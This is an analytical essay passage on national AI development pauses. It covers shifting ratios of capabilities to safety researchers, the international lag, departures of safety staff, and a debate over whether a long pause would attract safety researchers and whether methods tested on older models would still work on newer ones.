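This argument depends on whether researchers are counted only in the country still building AI or worldwide. Suppose two countries each have 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers. One country pauses, half of its capabilities researchers start working for the other country, and the rest stop. The country still building AI now has 15 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, up from 10. Worldwide, the ratio has fallen from 10 to 7.5, because 50 capabilities researchers have stopped and all 20 safety researchers are still working.

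In this example, the pause makes things worse if companies use only the safety research done nearby, but helps if they adopt good methods from anywhere. Published methods can cross borders easily, but a careless company may still refuse to spend the money to apply them. The result also depends on how many researchers move. If 90 of the 100 moved, the worldwide ratio would be 9.5, and the pause would achieve very little.

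The lag between countries gives a rough idea of how soon a national pause would stop limiting the world's best models. If American companies had stopped in December 2026 and Chinese developers had continued at their recent pace, the best Chinese open-weight model would have matched the best public American one in about three months. It might have taken longer, because American companies also have stronger unreleased models and Chinese developers learn from American work. Safety researchers could then have downloaded the Chinese model, so they would not have had to use old models for long, but the company building it would have been outside the reach of American law.

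OpenAI's pauses were too short to test the prediction about researcher movement. By August, the company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, and two people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Four departures for unknown reasons are weak evidence, but they suggest that fast development can also drive away safety-conscious staff. A pause might therefore help a company keep its most cautious staff, even if some of the least cautious leave.

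### Whether a long pause would attract new researchers

Supporters of a long pause expect it to attract far more people to safety research than it drives away. In an online discussion about how an AI company might prepare for a pause, one participant argued that a pause of several years would lead an enormous number of people to work on AI safety. They would do so partly for money, because more capable models would be worth a great deal and safety research would be the way to get permission to build them. The participant also argued that other groups would gain access to models as capable as the best ones when the pause began, so safety research would no longer depend on a few companies.

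A pause gives companies a financial motive to fund safety research only if the results can end the pause. A company can wait out a pause with a fixed end date, and it has no reward to work for if nobody believes the pause will ever end. Also, a university group that proves a larger model safe would benefit every company at once, so each company might prefer to let someone else pay for the research.

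Another participant doubted that a pause would be orderly enough for any of this. Governments would have to give many people the latest models while stopping them from using those models for capabilities research. The pause would be fragile and by default would not last several years. Investors and students need to expect a long pause before they commit to a new field, so a fragile one could attract few people even if it lasted.

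The number of people working on technical safety research also roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 without a pause in AI development. Some of them probably joined because new models alarmed or interested them. A pause might make the problem look less urgent and remove that reason to join, even as it created a financial reason.

The two sides also disagreed about what the newcomers could achieve with old models. The doubter compared relying on them to trying to improve a modern airliner's engines by studying only propeller planes from the Second World War. He suggested that a safety method might have a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models, so its chance of still working would fall to 56 percent after two generations and 32 percent after four. Researchers would therefore have to keep testing it on the newest models.

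The supporter replied that a method with such a failure rate is not worth relying on, with or without frontier models. In his view, the purpose of a pause is to find methods whose risk of failure quickly approaches zero. If the risk starts at 25 percent and halves with each generation, the chance that the method keeps working levels off at about 58 percent, whereas that chance falls toward zero if the risk stays constant.

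Nobody knows whether such methods exist. If they do, researchers might find them through theory and through experiments that compare small models with larger ones. A training limit would allow both. If they don't, a long pause could produce a lot of safety research that needed extensive retesting as soon as training resumed. The supporter accepted that frontier models might speed up the research, though he had struggled to get them to do the kind of work he thought relevant.

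They also disagreed about who should do the research. Another participant thought staff at frontier companies would be the best placed in the world, because they have the expertise and a few months' more experience with the strongest models. A critic answered that these companies would also have the strongest reasons to restart development. Their staff would have spent years in a culture of building larger models, and many would become rich if development resumed. He thought many of them should leave for organizations better suited to safety work. If he was right, a company's promise to move its own researchers to safety work during a pause would be less useful than letting them take their skills and access to the models elsewhere.
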